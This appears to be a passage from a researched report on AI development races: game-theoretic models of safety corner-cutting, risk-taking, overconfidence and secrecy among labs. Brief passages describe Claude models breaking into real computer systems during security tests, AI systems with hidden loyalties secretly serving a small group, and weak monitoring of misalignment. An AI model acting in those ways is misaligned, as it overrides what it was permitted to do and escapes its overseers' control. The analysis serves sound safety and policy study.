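One might expect developers to be more careful if a disaster would ruin all of them. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it would make no difference to when they release their AI. Two rivals are each able to release an AI at a cost I. With probability q it works, and whoever released it gains its full value, V, while the other gets nothing. With probability 1 − q there is a disaster, which costs each of them D. The expected payoffs are:

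- for the leader, who releases the AI: qV − (1 − q)D − I
- for the follower, who does not: −(1 − q)D

A developer faces the same expected loss from disaster whether it leads or follows, so leading is better whenever qV is greater than I, however terrible the disaster would be. But the leader can expect to gain from the release only if qV is greater than I + (1 − q)D. When V is high enough to meet the first condition but not the second, developers rush to release an AI even though they expect to lose by it. Tan calls this range of V the "suicide region".

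For example, suppose the AI has an even chance of working, a release costs 1, and a disaster costs 10. Rivals will rush to release the AI once its value is above 2, but the leader can expect to gain only if the value is above 12. If a disaster costs 100, the leader needs a value above 102, but the rivals will still rush once it is above 2.

The result depends on what happens if one developer holds back. In Tan's model, the other developer releases an AI that is just as dangerous, so holding back prevents nothing. If holding back sometimes stopped the release, or gave researchers more time to make the AI safe, the harm from a disaster would no longer cancel out. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two countries decide whether to cooperate before the race has begun. In that model, mutual restraint can last if a disaster would harm a country more than moving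 first would benefit it. The cancellation is therefore most plausible late in a race, between rivals who are both ready to release and don't trust each other.

So far Tan's rivals have been identical, so their character doesn't affect which one leads. In a variation, a developer believes its own AI is safer than its rival's. This gives it an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". The premium equals the loss from a disaster multiplied by the difference in safety. If the developer thinks its AI has a 60 per cent chance of working and its rival's has 50 per cent, and a disaster would cause a loss of 10, the premium is 1. That covers the whole cost of release, so the developer would release its AI even if the AI were worth nothing to it.

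The developers in the greatest hurry may therefore be those who worry most about disaster and are most confident in their own precautions. The race favours a careful developer if that confidence is justified and an overconfident one if it isn't. The unilateralist's curse similarly favours the overconfident among well-meaning groups.

### When rivals care differently about winning

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, allows the rivals to differ in how much risk of disaster they would accept to win. Each decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI stronger and more likely to win, but also make a disaster more likely. Only the loosest restrictions matter for safety, because one dangerous AI is enough to harm everyone.

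In equilibria where nobody chooses at random, they nevertheless all end up with equally loose restrictions. The most reckless developer sets the level of danger for all of them, so a stricter one can loosen its restrictions to match and raise its chance of winning without adding to the danger. Because everyone matches the most reckless developer, it gains no advantage, and each of N rivals wins with probability 1/N.

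The exception is someone who places no value on winning. Polborn gives the example of Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, who heard that an atomic bomb might make the ocean explode. Compton first thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to take any such risk. He later accepted a risk of up to about three in a million.

A developer that cares only about the consequences has no reason to stay strict in this model, because its strictness makes nobody safer. It would need another motive to stay strict, such as not wanting to be responsible for the gamble, and it would then lose more often. If its restrictions made its AI half as strong as that of its only rival, then under Polborn's formula it would win a third of the time with odds proportional to strength, and a ninth of the time with odds proportional to the cube of strength.

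The models disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's model, a race between two developers can be the most dangerous, because with many rivals a slight loosening of precautions is less likely to change who wins. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, and finds that they spend a larger share on speed when the industry's resources are split among more firms. Depending on which model is closer to the truth, a donor who funded an additional careful laboratory could therefore increase the danger by adding a competitor.

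Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when there are more than a certain number of firms, they all keep racing even though building the AI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that dropped out would still suffer in a catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources always speeds up the race, but in a less crowded market it can make the outcome safer, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions.

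### What restraint costs a single developer

The same three economists find that a firm can slow its competitors by convincingly committing to go slowly itself. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives some idea of how much this would achieve. In the model, three identical laboratories each choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. The model covers the period between AI that automates the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In a race, each laboratory devotes 50 per cent, the period lasts 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, each devotes 0.06 per cent, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6 per cent.

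The laboratories race mainly because each takes into account only a third of the danger it creates and can improve its chance of winning a commercial prize by arriving early. Safety audits remove neither reason, so Gan expects that the voluntary accord AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 will not slow them down. A common rule slows every laboratory by the same amount and leaves each with a one-in-three chance of the prize. The rule would be harder to maintain if laboratories could hide their progress.

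The numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the reward for speed so that racing laboratories would choose to spend 50 per cent. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25 per cent instead, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent.

If only one laboratory adopts the slow pace, the other two reduce their spending from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Under Gan's formula for the prize, the slow laboratory's chance of winning falls from one in three to about one in eighty. A laboratory that cut its spending only to 10 per cent would still win about one time in five, but the chance of catastrophe would be 68 per cent.

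These odds may overstate the slow laboratory's chances if the prize is a decisive advantage. Gan treats the prize as commercial leadership, which a latecomer can still win because customers may switch to a later product. A year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by only 2.5. If the first to arrive could stop everyone else from catching up, a favoured group that slowed down alone would have almost no chance of winning unless it began with a large lead.

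## Does winner-take-all competition favour those who accept more risk?

A contender can take risks by skipping safety work, or by staking its own position on something that will probably fail, such as an unproven design for its next AI system. If the winner takes everything, coming last is no worse than coming second, and economists have long suspected that such contests favour people who like to gamble.

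### Why a wide spread can beat a good average

Suppose ten students compete for a scholarship that goes to whoever gets the highest mark in an exam. Nine of them study the whole syllabus and score 70. The tenth studies a quarter of it thoroughly, and scores 90 if the right topic comes up and 20 if it doesn't. The tenth student's average mark is only 37.5, but wins the scholarship one time in four, while each of the others wins one time in twelve. If the college paid students for every mark, the tenth would earn far less on average than the rest.

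If one contender gambles while all the others play safe, the gambler has a better than equal chance of winning when the gamble's probability of success is greater than one divided by the number of contenders. This threshold falls as the field grows, from one in two with two contenders to one in ten with ten.

### Small fields and large ones

Winner-take-all contests do not always favour gamblers, as Dekel and Scotchmer (1999) showed in *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games*. In their model, members of a large population meet in random groups of a fixed size. Each member inherits an option, either safe or a gamble, and gets a result from it. Only the member with the best result in each group has offspring, who inherit the same option. If an option wins more than its share in every possible mix of players, its users eventually take over the population.

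In the second example, a safe option always gives a result of 1, while a gamble gives 2.5 with probability one-third and 0.25 otherwise. Both average 1. In a group of two, a gambler beats a safe rival only when the gamble succeeds. Gamblers therefore lose two times in three and die out. The size of the win makes no difference, because a result of 1.01 would also have beaten the safe rival.

Other gambles do win against a single rival. In another of Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, a gamble gives 1.5 two-thirds of the time and nothing otherwise. It also averages 1, and it beats the safe option two times in three. But it loses five times in nine to the gamble that can give 2.5. Each of the three options beats one of the others and loses to the third, as in rock, paper, scissors, so we can't say in general whether a contest between two rivals favours more risk.

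In large enough groups, the option with the better extreme upper tail takes over. This means that, above some level, it is at least as likely to exceed any given result, and more likely to exceed some. If two options have the same average and one is simply a more spread-out version of the other, the riskier one has the better upper tail. But an option can also have a better upper tail because it is better all round, so a large contest may still favour a careful contender who is exceptionally able.

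A gamble that is a disadvantage in two-way contests becomes an advantage when there are five contenders. To illustrate this, the following figures extend Dekel and Scotchmer's second example. Each gamble has a 2/3 chance of failing, and one of the gamblers wins unless all their gambles fail, so k gamblers have a combined chance of winning of 1 − (2/3)ᵏ.

| Gamblers among five contenders | Their share of the field | Chance that a gambler wins | Chance for each gambler | Chance for each safe contender |
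|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 2 | 40 per cent | 56 per cent | 28 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 3 | 60 per cent | 70 per cent | 23 per cent | 15 per cent |
| 4 | 80 per cent | 80.2 per cent | 20.1 per cent | 19.8 per cent |

With five contenders, the gamblers win more than their share in every mix of gamblers and safe players, though only slightly more when four of the five gamble. Five is the smallest field in which this happens. Each of the five improves its chances by gambling, whatever the others do, whereas each of two contenders would improve its chances by playing safe.

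A long shot of this kind therefore lowers the chance of winning for whoever takes it if the contest for control is between two states, but raises it if the contest is among a handful of companies. The gain is modest on these figures. A lone gambler is only twice as likely to win as a safe rival, and the chance of a favoured group that plays safe falls from 20 to 17 per cent. The group could protect itself by gambling too. But if all five gamble, each again wins one time in five, and 13 per cent of the time every gamble fails. The winner's result is then 0.25, far below what any of them could have had for certain.

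The illustration also assumes that the gambles succeed or fail independently. If four companies bet on the same unproven technique, they succeed or fail together, and the fifth company, which played it safe, wins two times in three.

### One contest or many

Dekel and Scotchmer studied selection repeated over generations, which can turn a small advantage into a complete takeover. In the same example, gamblers who start as a fifth of the population become a majority after three rounds if they meet in groups of five, but fall to about 7 per cent if they meet in pairs. A single contest for control has no later rounds, so an edge of 80.2 per cent against 80 makes almost no difference.

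The people who lead AI companies have usually already succeeded in many contests for jobs, funding and customers, and those earlier contests may have selected for appetite for risk. That would change who enters the final contest, even if taking more risk gave no advantage in it.

Dekel and Scotchmer also modelled a contest in which the whole population competes at once, where the case for risk-taking is weaker. In one example, the first option gives 1 or 2 with equal chances and the second gives 0 or 2. The first is plainly better, and its users take over when the population meets in small random groups. When everybody competes in one large contest, somebody nearly always gets a 2, so it rarely matters whether an unlucky player gets 1 or 0. The population then spends about half its time using each option. An option does prevail in this kind of contest if it can produce results that the other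 can't, provided the population is large and its members rarely switch options.

That example also applies to careful contenders, because the first option's advantage is that its bad results are less bad. One user of it would win 62.5 per cent of contests against one user of the second option, where an equal share is 50 per cent, but only 22.5 per cent against four, where an equal share is 20 per cent. A company that is good at avoiding failures therefore gains less from that skill as the number of competitors grows.

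Risk-taking also weakens the link between skill and success. Fang and Noe (2021), in *Less Competition, More Meritocracy?*, show that when many contestants compete for a few promotions, they adopt high-risk strategies, so their performance is a poorer guide to their ability. *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003) finds that limiting the number of contestants can make the best one more likely to win. A donor who backs the ablest group can expect its ability to count for less in a crowded race.

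### Contenders who fall behind

A contender's position in the race may decide whether it gambles. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models two identical rivals who can see each other's progress. At every moment, each can drop out or pay to continue. A rival who continues can advance at a steady rate or make a risky move, which may carry it forwards or backwards. The breakthrough can come at any time, and whoever is ahead when it comes takes the whole prize.

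The follower in this model gambles for as long as it stays in the race, no matter how poor the gamble's average return. If both sides advanced steadily, the gap would never close, and the follower would spend resources and still lose. It drops out once it falls too far behind.

Whether the leader takes risks depends on how much progress the risky move brings on average. If it brings no more than the safe move, the leader plays safe and starts to gamble only if the follower overtakes it. If the average return is high enough, both gamble throughout. At intermediate returns, the leader plays safe while the race is close but gambles when the follower is about to give up, hoping to make it quit.

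Liu also finds that followers keep competing for longer when the prize is large relative to the cost of competing, and that the gap at which they give up grows without limit as the prize does. A decisive advantage is about as large a prize as possible, so this suggests that trailing contenders in a contest for control would keep taking risks long after followers in an ordinary commercial race had given up.

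Since the two rivals are identical, the follower's gambling is an incentive effect, and the race doesn't select for a taste for risk.

Evidence from outside the laboratory mostly fits this pattern. *Evidence Gathering under Competitive and Noncompetitive Rewards* (Brookins, Brown and Ryvkin, 2024) reviews research in which mutual fund managers who were below the industry average at midyear made their portfolios riskier. It also cites a study that found the reverse, with leading managers taking more risk and trailing ones less.

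### An experiment with an AI race

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested some of these ideas on people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that it had a 20 per cent chance of ending each round.

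The player who had gone further at the end received 100 units of money, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner who had played Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent cap had a 30 per cent chance of a setback.

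Always choosing Unsafe was usually ruinous under the 90 per cent cap. Over a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe could expect about 59 units each, and two who always chose Unsafe about 7 each. But a Safe player with an Unsafe rival could expect only about 5, so playing Safe made sense only for someone who trusted the rival to play Safe too.

The researchers analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people, and neither of their two main preregistered predictions held. They expected people to play Safe more often under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap, but the share of Unsafe choices was about 56 per cent in both. They also expected attitudes to risk to predict participants' choices. Before the race, each participant had picked one of six coin-flip bets, ranging from a guaranteed 28 units to an even chance of 2 or 70. Those who picked riskier bets were no more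 likely to play Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 per cent cap after participants had behaved differently from the original model's predictions. With the cap, unsafe choices rose to 64 per cent, so people did respond to a large enough difference in danger.

The other findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for them after seeing their predictions fail. The clearest is that, in one analysis, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had just done so. In the analysis the researchers had registered in advance, this association was weaker and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

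The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. After both players chose Safe in a round, the one ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant only when the analysis also accounted for players' first moves. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, by contrast, those further ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose it again.

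Winners tended to have played Unsafe more often than losers, but the rules partly guarantee this. Both players had the same number of rounds and Unsafe moves covered more distance, so anyone who won outright must have made more of them. The finding follows from the design of the game, in which unsafe play brings speed, and is not evidence about whether it does so in real races.

The null result on risk attitudes is more informative, because if people with a large appetite for risk are no more likely than others to play Unsafe, they have no special advantage in a race that rewards unsafe play. The rival's example seems to have influenced participants' choices more than temperament did, which suggests an incentive effect. But this is weak evidence about the leaders of AI companies or states, because the experiment measured risk attitudes with a single choice between small sums. Every participant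 also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition.

### What contenders know about their rivals

People sometimes gamble in contests even when it lowers their chances of winning. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), in *No guts, no glory*, ran tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10 per cent of participants played that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the researchers reduced the number of contestants or stopped telling them what the winners had done.

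In the experiment by Brookins and colleagues, participants predicted whether most of 15 hidden cards were red or green. They could turn over some of the cards first, but this left them less time or money for further predictions. This roughly parallels testing an AI system before release, since gathering more evidence reduces mistakes but slows progress. When participants knew nothing about each other, those who competed for pay could be more careful than those whose pay depended only on their own score. When they saw both their rivals' scores and how much evidence those rivals had gathered, the competitors became less careful than the non-competitors. Seeing only one of the two had little effect on the competitors.

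Copying lucky winners may explain Eriksen and Kvaløy's result. In a large field, the winner will often be someone who took a large risk and got lucky, and the many who took similar risks and lost attract less attention. A company that studies the current leader in AI could likewise overestimate how often such risks succeed. Copying does not explain the card experiment, however, because Brookins and colleagues found no evidence that participants imitated their peers.

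### Overconfident contenders

The contenders in these models and experiments mostly knew they were taking risks, but overconfident contenders take risks without realising it because they overestimate their own strength. *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (Johnson and Fowler, 2009) models two individuals who can each claim a prize. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, both lose something in the fight, and the stronger wins the prize. Each claims the prize only if it believes it is the stronger, and each makes errors in judging the other's strength.

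Overconfident individuals enter some fights that they are bound to lose, but they also claim prizes that stronger, more cautious rivals leave, and they never walk away from a prize they could have won. In the more realistic version of the model, overconfidence spreads through the population when the prize is worth more than about 0.7 times what an individual loses by fighting, and underconfidence spreads when it is worth less. People who judge their own strength accurately prevail only if the prize and the loss from fighting are exactly balanced.

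The best degree of overconfidence also rises with uncertainty about rivals' strength. Johnson and Fowler therefore expect high overconfidence in international relations, among new and untested leaders, and with novel technologies, as long as the prize is large enough. A contest for control of AI could combine all three. But if the contest could end in a major war, the losses from fighting could exceed the prize by enough to favour underconfident actors instead.

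*Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) simulated a contest more like one for control of the world. About 50 states shared a grid of 900 provinces, and each attacked a neighbour when it thought it would probably win. Some overestimated their own resources and others underestimated them, but all judged their neighbours' resources accurately. Most of the 200 simulations ended with a single state left, and overconfident states came to dominate. In one typical run, the states that prevailed overestimated their resources by a factor of about four.

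The researchers call the main reason the lottery effect. Overconfident states lost more wars, and many perished, but they fought so often that a few had a run of early victories, which gave them more resources for the next war. States with extreme overconfidence did badly. The simulation left out defensive alliances, which would protect weak states and reduce the advantage of overconfidence.

Overconfidence became even more useful when states required better odds before attacking. When every state waits for an overwhelming advantage, realistic states pass up many wars that they would win, and overconfident states fight those wars. If contenders are all cautious, the one that overestimates its own strength may therefore benefit.

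Evidence from real wars and a laboratory experiment is less favourable to boldness. Johnson and colleagues cite research showing that states that started wars have lost between a quarter and a half of them since 1500, and a majority since 1945. *Self-confidence, Overconfidence and Prenatal Testosterone Exposure* reports a laboratory experiment in which overconfident participants earned eight or nine pounds less than the others. Neither finding rules out the lottery effect, in which most overconfident contenders can do badly while one of them wins everything. But that effect comes from simulations, and nobody has measured it among real contenders for power.

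Overconfidence is also different from ruthlessness. A group that overrates its abilities may be entirely honest with its rivals, so this kind of selection would worsen the winner's judgement but not necessarily its values. It would produce more ruthless winners only if ruthless people were more often overconfident or more willing to take risks. Psychologists have asked whether the latter is true of people with dark traits.

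### Well-meaning contenders who underestimate the danger

Contenders may also be wrong about the danger to everyone else. Those who underestimate it most will tend to act first, even if every contender has good motives. This is another instance of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues compare to the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders have to guess what an oil field is worth, the highest bidder has usually guessed too high and pays too much.

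Suppose that five laboratories estimate the chance that a new AI system would cause a catastrophe. The true chance is 15 per cent, and the estimates are right on average, with a typical error of five percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 9 per cent. With ten laboratories, it will average about 7 per cent. If each laboratory will release the system once it thinks the risk is low enough, the one that most underestimates the risk effectively makes the decision, even if all of them care equally about public safety.

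The design of the hydrogen bomb became public in a similar way. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how the bomb worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, so they worked out the mechanism and published it. This one group's decision was enough to end the secrecy, even though all four governments had chosen to maintain it.

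The saviour premium in Tan's model also pushes well-meaning developers to go first. Tan presents it as a version of the unilateralist's curse, but the two work differently. Under the curse, the first to act is the one who thinks the technology least dangerous. Under the saviour premium, a developer may think the technology extremely dangerous and still hurry, because it trusts its rivals even less than itself. Backing the group that worries most about catastrophe would therefore guard against the curse but could worsen the rush that the saviour premium causes.

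Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors are independent and cancel out on average. If everyone makes the same mistake, even the most pessimistic contender may be too optimistic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that policymakers who have no experience of superintelligent AI are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which could lead states to underestimate the risk of losing control of it. It adds that this complacency might also make preventive war less likely, since a state that doesn't take superintelligence seriously has less reason to attack a rival that is building it.

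Sharing evidence or letting the whole group decide would reduce the curse. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The moratorium held until they met at Asilomar, California, the following February and settled on safety guidelines. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that where no institution exists to make group decisions, everyone capable of acting could hold a majority vote and respect the result.

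They acknowledge that deferring to the group isn't always right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most officials with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They also point out that a vote among those able to act may be biased, because people who thought the project a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to carry it out. A vote among the laboratories in a race for control would leave out any that had judged the race too dangerous to join.

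## Does secrecy help a contender win?

A contender can hide how its AI systems work, which makes them harder to copy, and what they can do, which keeps rivals and governments from reacting in time. It can also restrict who may use them, which can leave a few insiders in sole control of the strongest AI.

### Protecting a lead from copying

A rival can learn a lot about an AI model just by using it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Researchers regard this as a useful and legitimate technique, but American AI companies restrict its use by competitors.

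In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024 (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*). The agencies said the firms hid their identities by using intermediaries, and saved a great deal of time and money. They called distillation the core of the firms' strategy. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as standard practice, and that two people familiar with Chinese developers considered it one of several reasons the gap had narrowed.

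If the agencies are even partly right, a company that sells access to its best model also gives away some of its lead. It could keep the model for its own use, but it would lose the sales that help pay for the next one. Losing those sales would matter less to a contender close to a decisive advantage, since control would be worth far more than a few years of sales.

### Hiding progress from rivals who would respond

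Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. Each firm can choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. The firms face no danger until one's capability exceeds what safety research can handle, after which a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment. Each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

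Suppose first that each firm can see the other's progress. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' maximum speed. A unit of development raises a firm's own profits at a rate α and lowers its rival's at a rate β. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). If the danger beyond the threshold is constant, the firms can sustain restraint only when the rate of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β). At a lower rate, each firm prefers to race whatever the other does.

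Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each new system stays hidden for a fixed period before its release, so a firm can race for that long before its rival notices. The rival then starts racing too, but too late to close the gap. A longer period gives the firm a larger lead and a stronger temptation to cheat.

To illustrate, suppose that g is one-half, α is 50 per cent a year, β is 30 per cent, and the firms discount future profits at 30 per cent a year. Fudenberg and Koh's formula then gives these limits on how long systems can stay hidden before restraint breaks down:

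| Yearly rate of disaster beyond the threshold | Longest hidden period that restraint can survive |
|---|---|
| Below 10 per cent | Restraint fails even without hiding |
| 12 per cent | 8 months |
| 15 per cent | 22 months |
| 20 per cent | 4 years and 7 months |
| 25 per cent or more | Any length |

A firm that raced undetected for 22 months would gain a lead equal to 11 months of full-speed development. Greater danger makes restraint more stable because a firm that cheated would also suffer in a disaster. But even when restraint is possible, both firms may race, since each has reason to race if it expects the other to.

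The two firms have the same motives, so the result is an incentive effect. If one firm kept its word and the other didn't, there would be a selection effect, because the firm that broke the agreement would benefit from hiding its system. The model may understate the value of hiding in a contest for control. In the model, a hidden system earns nothing until its release, but a real company could use one to speed up its own research.

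Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal their progress, for example by letting an outside evaluator track their unreleased systems. Information helps in their model because a firm that sees its rival cheating can retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation discourages cheating. In the 2016 race model, teams were safest when they knew nobody's capabilities, but those teams chose their precautions once and could not respond to each other afterwards.

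More information does not always help, even when firms can respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, firms can stop developing but cannot restart. If news of a rival's decision to stop travels too slowly, both may race until disaster. Faster news tempts each firm to wait for the other to stop first. When firms trust each other only moderately, this can keep them from stopping immediately, unless news is so fast that waiting gains them little.

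Gan finds that if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule. Gan adds that publication falls short of this in practice because laboratories publish late and keep some research private, and because foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Exclusive access and hidden loyalties

A company's leaders can also hide its strongest AI from their own colleagues. In Forethought's report on coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that a chief executive or government official could cite security or productivity to demand sole access to the latest systems. That person would then have better advice on strategy, persuasion and the law than anyone who might want to stop them.

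A related danger is hidden loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve the public or its owner but secretly advances the interests of one person or small group. Davidson and colleagues think hidden loyalties could be very hard to detect, especially if the project is technically far ahead of its overseers. Exclusive access makes the problem worse, because the people best equipped to find a hidden loyalty may be the ones who wanted it there. The danger depends on AI much more capable than the systems that existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote their report in 2025.

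This kind of secrecy matters mainly in the second stage of the contest, which decides who commands the AI. Hiding information from rivals would make it easier for one member of the favoured group to take command if it also meant hiding that information from regulators, auditors and most of the staff.

Davidson and colleagues treat secrecy about the technology differently from secrecy about its use. They want developers to guard their systems closely, even against senior executives, but to share information about what the systems can do, what rules they follow and how the company uses its computing power. They also want several independent bodies to have access to the strongest capabilities, so that no small group has them to itself. A group loses little protection against copying if it accepts this scrutiny but keeps its technical methods secret.

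### What secrecy costs

Secrecy means fewer people can spot mistakes. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its Claude models' activity, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which the models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed some records, which staff found only while gathering material to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. Those records contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. It might have noticed the omission eventually, but preparing for outside scrutiny revealed it within weeks.

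Secrecy probably hurts recruitment too, although this is harder to document. Scientists build careers on published work, and a secretive project can't tell applicants much about what they would be joining. It might be most likely to lose people who want to know how their work will be used, and if so, secrecy would also worsen the group's judgement.

Secrets also leak, and giving evaluators access creates new places they can leak from. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to public AI models in March, and in May searched METR's systems for weak points and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. The distillation campaigns didn't need a leak, because customers could query the models directly. A contender therefore can't count on secrecy to protect a lead for long unless it also stops selling access to its best models.

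Rivals may assume the worst about a project they can't see. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model firms that think a rival might never stop, however great the danger. If each firm thinks this likely enough, every equilibrium in the model is a race that ends in disaster. A cautious firm that hides its caution along with its progress may therefore push its rivals to go faster.

A hidden lead can help a contender quickly, but the drawbacks of secrecy grow over time. Secrecy is therefore most likely to help a contender that is already near a decisive advantage and needs to hide for only a few months. In a race lasting many years, errors, leaks and suspicious rivals can gradually reduce that benefit.

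### How much outsiders can see

In 2026, Anthropic gave an unusually close look at its work to outsiders, who learned things that its public account had not made clear. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. The three METR reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, but did neither.

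They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR soon gained more access. According to Akinai (2026), writing for a Japanese news site, Anthropic announced on 15 October that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic would have no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The following month, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models' catastrophic risks had been low in July, but thought it plausible that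 the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

These criticisms could mislead a donor who is comparing companies. Evaluators will publish the weaknesses of a company that gives them access, while a company that refuses may look better because nobody has checked it. If donors, customers or governments react only to published faults, they reward companies for secrecy.

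In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a breach of trust. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

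The researchers gave a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident involving its AI agents. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed the company had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests, and the researchers' joint letter says he was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers also feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

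OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders can't tell whether it was enforcing a reasonable rule or punishing inconvenient candour. Either way, employees who are unsure what they may share have a reason to tell evaluators less.

Even an evaluator with full access to a company may have to rely on judgement to assess how safe it is. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI would try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make risk claims precise enough to verify.

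### Does secrecy mark bad intentions?

Careful people also keep dangerous knowledge secret. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of discovery.

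Withholding the methods is weak evidence of the companies' motives, because a careful company trying to protect the public would be about as likely to do it as a ruthless one trying to keep a valuable weapon. The likelihood ratio in the odds rule is therefore close to 1.

The companies' other actions are more informative. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, confirmed publicly that they exist, and urged everyone to switch sooner to newer standards that don't have them. Once people have switched, the findings will be of little use to an attacker, so a company that planned to exploit the weaknesses would have had good reason to stay silent.

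Anthropic's earlier conduct is also consistent with caution. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The company therefore withheld findings that attackers might use against the public while publishing those they could not yet use.

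Much of this evidence rests on the companies' word. They said they told the government promptly, but nobody can check this without knowing when they found the weaknesses. Outsiders can't examine the findings either. A cryptography blog post about Anthropic's July results, *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), explains that even a computer-checked proof may need human experts to confirm that it proves the right statement. The companies may also have had selfish reasons to come forward, such as fear of blame if someone else found the weaknesses first.

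Secrecy can concentrate power even when it is well meant. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) warns that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming exclusive to two laboratories and the officials they consult. The US government spies on foreign communications as well as protecting its own, so it may have an advantage over most other states until the rest of the world has changed its encryption.

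## Do ruthless people rise to power more often?

Cutting corners, taking big risks and hiding progress can each help a contender, but well-meaning people sometimes do all three. These methods tend to produce winners with bad values only if people with bad values use them more than others do and still reach positions from which they can compete. Psychologists and economists have studied whether each condition holds, mostly among office workers, students and elected politicians.

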